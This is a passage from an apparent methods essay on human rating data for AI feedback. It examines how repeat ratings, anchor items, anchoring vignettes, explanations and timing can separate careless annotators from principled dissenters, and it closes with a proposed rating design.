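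*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) found nearly the opposite. Three annotators scored 1,000 Estonian texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). Four months later, two of them re-scored 250 texts. The researchers had chosen 220 of these because one annotator's score had been more than 50 points from the average of the other two. The two annotators' new scores correlated with their own old ones at 0.58 and 0.42, but with each other's new scores at 0.68. If settled personal standards had caused the original disagreements, each annotator's new scores should have matched their own old scores more closely than the other annotator's new ones.

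Selecting the largest disagreements also selected the scores that chance had affected most, and such scores tend to be less extreme the second time. The figures therefore understate how stable people's ratings normally are, but they are still a good reason not to treat a very large disagreement, on its own, as a sign of different values.

In interviews, one of the two annotators felt that after several subjective texts in a row, they had begun to look for signs of objectivity in the next, which may explain some of the noise. Both recognised some of the texts but did not remember their earlier scores, so memory probably did not make them look more consistent than they were.

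Changes in a rater's labels can also follow a pattern. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled the role each played in the story. Months later, the expert divided the myths in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. The sequence of labels was similar but shifted one step earlier or later. A simple count of matching labels would make the expert look careless.

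Ghafouri and colleagues studied PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of conversations with language models, and found 44 cases in which the same person rated identical exchanges at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 of the cases to people who had no real preference, 14 to preferences made up on the spot, four to errors such as not reading the response, and one to a real but unsettled view.

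The researchers assigned these causes by judging the content. They classed all 18 inconsistencies about greetings and similar exchanges as missing preferences because they could not think of any preference someone might have about a greeting. The scores show only that the person was inconsistent, since a rater with no view and one who did not read the reply could both have given 10, 50 and 100.

### Removing inconsistent raters

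Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated removing the less consistent raters from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. They report that, with five raters per prompt, this removal flipped the majority's harm judgment on 18.6% of prompts.

PluriHarms measured inconsistency without repeated ratings, because no annotator rated the same prompt twice. It sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy, and calculated how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme. It then divided this by the variation expected if the annotator's ratings were grouped at random. An annotator might think it harmless to ask how a school records grades, but dangerous to ask for its pupils' personal details. Both prompts fall under privacy, so the measure counts the difference between the ratings as inconsistency, even if the annotator drew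 the distinction carefully and would draw it again.

The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts an average of 13.2 points more harmful than the other half. The half that was removed was therefore also the more permissive one, and some of the flipped judgments may reflect its members' opinions rather than noise.

The 18.6% figure may also be too high. In an appendix, the researchers count 17 flipped prompts using only the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 using only the less consistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 is about 11%, and the two counts together are about 18.7%. Either way, the choice of whom to remove clearly affects the labels. True repeats would be a much better test of whether the removed annotators were careless.

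### Stable for the wrong reasons

A rater can pass a repeat test without having a considered view. Someone who always clicks "safe" gives the same answers every time, as do many of the spammers that agreement-based filters miss. A prejudiced rater may also be consistent, as may one who has misunderstood the instructions, which is why Ghafouri and colleagues call consistency necessary but not sufficient.

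Software can also easily give consistent answers when a task is repeated. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), a person and the language model GPT-4o each labelled the topics of the same news articles twice. Agreement between the two rounds, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was about 0.80 for the person and 0.93 for the model. A rater who secretly uses a chatbot might therefore look more principled than one who does the work.

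Thoughtful people can also fail a repeat test. Ivo, the rater who decided that he had been too forgiving of unsupported claims, would score many responses differently a month later. A third rating would help distinguish him from Cal. If Ivo has settled on a new standard, his third set of scores should match his second, while Cal's would match neither earlier set.

### Anchor items outside the dispute

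Anchor items, whose correct rating the developer fixes in advance, can catch the person who always clicks "safe". They are fair to dissenters only if the correct rating doesn't depend on anyone's values. If a developer tested Dee on whether a response should help a teenager keep a secret, Dee would fail for disagreeing. A response about train times that contains an arithmetic mistake would test Dee's attention.

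In *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), 14 annotators labelled the sentiment of comments about a political uprising in Bangladesh. About 2% of the items were checks with known answers. Annotators whose agreement fell below a threshold had to stop, retrain on the ambiguous cases and qualify again. This procedure suits a project with a fixed definition of sentiment, but a developer who used it to collect opinions would train dissenters to give the majority's answers.

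Raters can disagree about an item even if earlier raters all agreed on it. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) concerns natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers had planned to use 12 items for quality control because the original annotators had all agreed on them, but new annotators disagreed even about these.

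Attentive raters also miss things. In *WarBias* (2026), a Ukrainian project on stereotypes about veterans and displaced people, annotators caught 79.8% of planted errors. A rater with that chance of catching each error would miss at least one of five errors about two-thirds of the time. A developer who removed people after one failure would therefore lose many careful raters.

Other checks look for patterns that hardly any opinion would explain. *CEI* (2026) asked annotators which emotion a speaker felt and how positive or negative it was. It flagged people who chose the same emotion for more than 80% of scenarios, or who combined joy with a strongly negative rating. It did not treat low agreement as a sign of poor work. These rules would not flag Dee. However, a rule against repeated answers would wrongly flag someone who read a batch of harmless responses and correctly called them all safe.

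### Comparing a stronger model with a weaker one

Developers can't give anchor items or repeats to ordinary chatbot users, who write their own prompts and occasionally choose between two answers. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other. An attentive user should choose the stronger model more often than chance, while a careless one should choose each model about half the time:

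P(user chooses the stronger model) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

Here η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1, and μ is the probability that a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model. If μ is 0.7, a user with an attentiveness of 0.5 chooses the stronger model 60% of the time. The method estimates each user's attentiveness from their choices and keeps only the attentive users' data for training.

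Only the product of η and μ − 1/2 affects the choices, so the method has the same problem as competence models. Cai and Li point out that an attentiveness of 1 with a μ of 0.6 gives the same 60% as an attentiveness of 0.2 with a μ of 1. They mostly assume that μ is known and the same for every user, and suggest having experts judge a few tens of comparisons to estimate it. That may be too few, because with 40 comparisons and a true μ of 0.6, the estimate has a standard error of 0.08. It could easily come out at 0.5, where the formula can't be used to estimate attentiveness.

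A shared μ also means that attentive users agree, on average, about which model is better. Suppose the stronger model gives longer and more cautious answers, and a user who reads everything prefers short, frank ones. This user might choose the stronger model half the time and get an attentiveness of 0. A user who chose it 30% of the time would also get 0, because the formula doesn't allow negative values. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking the prompts into account when μ varies. That helps with users who ask about different subjects, but each group's μ still needs a source other than its members' choices.

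The method would be safer if the two models differed only in something nobody disputes, such as how often they get facts wrong. The comparisons would then work much like anchor items.

### Separating the scale from the opinion

Anchoring vignettes deal with miscalibration rather than carelessness. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues proposed them in 2004 for surveys that compare countries. People in China reported having more say in government than people in Mexico did, although Mexicans had recently voted out a long-ruling party. Respondents also rated how much say fictional people with different amounts of influence had. Chinese respondents gave these people higher ratings too, and comparing each respondent's own answer with their ratings of the fictional people put Mexico ahead of China.

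For AI feedback, the vignettes could be responses with known faults to an ordinary prompt. Ana might give a response with no faults a 5, one with a small fault a 4, and one with a serious fault a 2. Ben, who scores everything a point lower, would give them 4, 3 and 1. If Ana gives a new response a 4 and Ben gives it a 3, both rate it the same as the response with the small fault. But if Ana gives it a 5 and Ben gives it a 3, they disagree about that response, and Ben's habit of scoring a point lower cannot explain why.

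This comparison assumes that all raters see the same quality in each vignette, and that each rater uses the scale the same way for vignettes as for other responses. The first assumption fails if the vignettes include contested content. Suppose every vignette contains a mild joke about religion that offends one rater, who scores them all a point lower. The correction would then raise all of that rater's scores by a point, including those for responses without such jokes. The second assumption fails if raters take more care over the vignettes, or relax their standard for real responses that took more effort to read.

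Vignettes also can't show whether Ben reads the labels differently or has higher standards, because he would rate the vignettes lower in either case and the correction would remove the difference. The developer would still have to ask him which responses it should release.

### Explanations and later review

Explanations can reveal a misreading that repeated ratings miss because the rater makes the same mistake each time. For example, a rater who writes "1, because this is the best answer" has reversed the scale.

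*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) combined explanations with a later review. Four annotators labelled 500 natural language inference items and wrote a sentence to justify each label, producing 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, without being told who had written it. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who gave it later upheld their own explanation.

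In one example, annotators compared a text saying that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for each preprint with the statement that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction because the text gives "5 or 6 cents, not $5". On review, that annotator rejected the explanation, presumably because a minimum price doesn't determine the maximum, but two of the others accepted it. A vote among the other annotators would have kept the label even though the annotator who gave it no longer believed it.

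Annotators upheld 88.6% of their own explanations. Of the 878 different labels the items received, 129 (15%) counted as errors, but many items still had two or more labels that the annotators who chose them stood by. Those annotators nearly fit the definition of a principled dissenter, who would stand by their rating on reflection.

However, the annotators read everyone's explanations before judging their own, so the review was not independent. Some may have noticed a mistake, and others may have deferred to the majority. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), people who checked tweets after seeing three earlier interpretations moved some contested cases towards the majority's reading. *RITE* (2026) guards against this by locking participants' own labels before showing them the automatic labels and the reasons for them. A feedback project could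 similarly ask for a new score, then show the rater their own explanation, and finally show other people's.

Chew and colleagues reanalysed the VariErr reviews to see whether the annotators had been measuring one shared truth. The largest variance was between judges (1.16), followed by items (0.94). Particular pairs of author and judge, whose agreement might reveal a shared interpretation, accounted for only 0.23. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual interpretations describe the data better than a single truth does. These numbers only weakly support that conclusion, because the variance between judges measures how readily each one accepted anybody's explanation, which is a kind of severity. Four of the 16 pairs were also people judging their own explanations, so any tendency to favour their own work would add to the 0.23. Chew and colleagues accept that such patterns are evidence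 of differing interpretations, not proof, since annotators might also agree because they share a shortcut or had the same training.

Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025), in *EVADE*, tried to replace the human review with language models, which wrote explanations for each possible label and then scored how well each explanation supported it. Removing the errors the models found improved later training more than removing the ones people had found. But the models initially gave reasons for nearly all three labels on every item, whereas people gave reasons for an average of 1.76. The scores can show whether a label is defensible, but not whether the rater chose it for the reason the model gave, so a label that Cal chose at random could survive because a model wrote a good argument for it.

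Explanations are useful even when raters agree. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found that annotators had given the same label for different readings of the text in about 13% of its data. Unrecorded reasons also make it hard to work out later why ratings changed. *Beyond the Keyword* (2026) settled 489 disagreements about Arabic posts on anxiety without recording why, and reports that it therefore could not examine the causes.

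The main drawback is the time it takes. Each VariErr annotator spent about 26 hours on the labels and explanations and 15 on the review, a total of nearly five minutes per item. People can also invent a plausible reason for a rating they gave on impulse, or ask a chatbot to write one.

### Response times

Rating times are most useful for catching scores submitted impossibly fast. A rater who scores a 300-word response within three seconds of seeing it has not read it. Other times are ambiguous, because a fast rater may be experienced and a slow one may have taken a break.

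Projects often have only rough timing data. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) measured the time between submissions and ignored gaps under one minute or over 20 minutes, since these probably meant skipped texts or breaks. That rule is sensible for studying whether annotators got faster with practice, but finding careless raters would require the short gaps it discards.

Times say nothing about values. Dee and Ana might take equally long over the teenager's question and reach opposite conclusions.

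### A rating design

A developer could combine these methods in a project where 60 raters each give 480 ratings. Each rating consists of a score from 1 to 5 and a judgment of whether the developer should release the response.

| Part | Ratings per rater | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| 15 anchor pairs: a sound response and a copy with a planted error, shown far apart | 30 | Attention |
| Vignettes with known faults, two at each of five levels | 10 | Use of the scale |
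| Ordinary responses that everyone rates | 20 | Severity and consistency |
| Contested responses that everyone rates, on four issues | 20 | Differences in values |
| Repeats of those 40 responses, at least two weeks later | 40 | Stability |
| Responses from the main pool, six raters each | 360 | The feedback the developer wants |

The main pool would contain 3,600 responses, and the checks would make up a quarter of the ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, and this design has 20 of each kind. The raters would also explain their scores for ten of the contested responses. At the end, they would re-score these without seeing their earlier answers, then say whether they still accept their explanations.

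If 10% of people hold a view, there is a 98.6% chance that at least two of 60 raters hold it, so another rater will usually corroborate a dissenter's pattern. The annotators in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* reported that their work got much worse after two hours, so 80 ratings per session, at about a minute each, would be a reasonable limit.

A rater passes an anchor pair by scoring the sound version higher. Someone who scores at random does this 40% of the time, and someone who always gives the same score never does. If the developer requires ten passes out of 15, about 3% of random scorers will meet the requirement, as will 94% of people who have an 80% chance of passing each pair. When a rater scores 20 responses twice, and the two sets of scores are unrelated, their correlation will be above 0.44 only about 2.5% of the time.

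The combination of results is more informative than any single check:

| Rater | Anchor pairs | Repeats, ordinary | Repeats, contested | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | Fails | Differ | Differ | Missing or irrelevant |
| Always gives the same score | Fails | No variation | No variation | Missing or irrelevant |
| Severe | Passes | Match | Match | Upheld |
| Has no settled view | Passes | Match | Differ | Often rejected |
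| Misread the instructions on contested topics | Passes | Match | Match | Show the misreading |
| Principled dissenter | Passes | Match | Match | Upheld |

Severe raters score the vignettes low too, so the developer can use the vignettes to identify them. The developer should decide whom to remove before comparing anyone with the majority on the contested responses. Otherwise, the developer will be tempted to look harder for faults in the raters who disagree with the majority.

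Even with this extra data, some raters would be hard to tell apart. A rater who reads ordinary responses but clicks through the contested ones looks like someone with no settled view, unless they answer too fast to have read them. Someone who has changed their mind also looks like this after rating the same response twice, so the developer would need a third rating from the few people affected. A prejudiced rater can pass every check and sincerely stand by their explanations, and so can a rater who has a chatbot do the work. The vignettes won't reveal whether the whole pool is stricter than the public, because they only show how each rater uses the scale.

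The checks also cover only part of each rater's work. In *WarBias*, the six annotators who did the longest sessions all rejected fewer items after their twentieth item than before it. A developer who put all the checks at the start would test raters when they are freshest, so the anchor pairs should be spread across every session. Even then, a conclusion about Dee drawn from 20 contested responses applies to the 360 in the main pool only if Dee rated those just as carefully.
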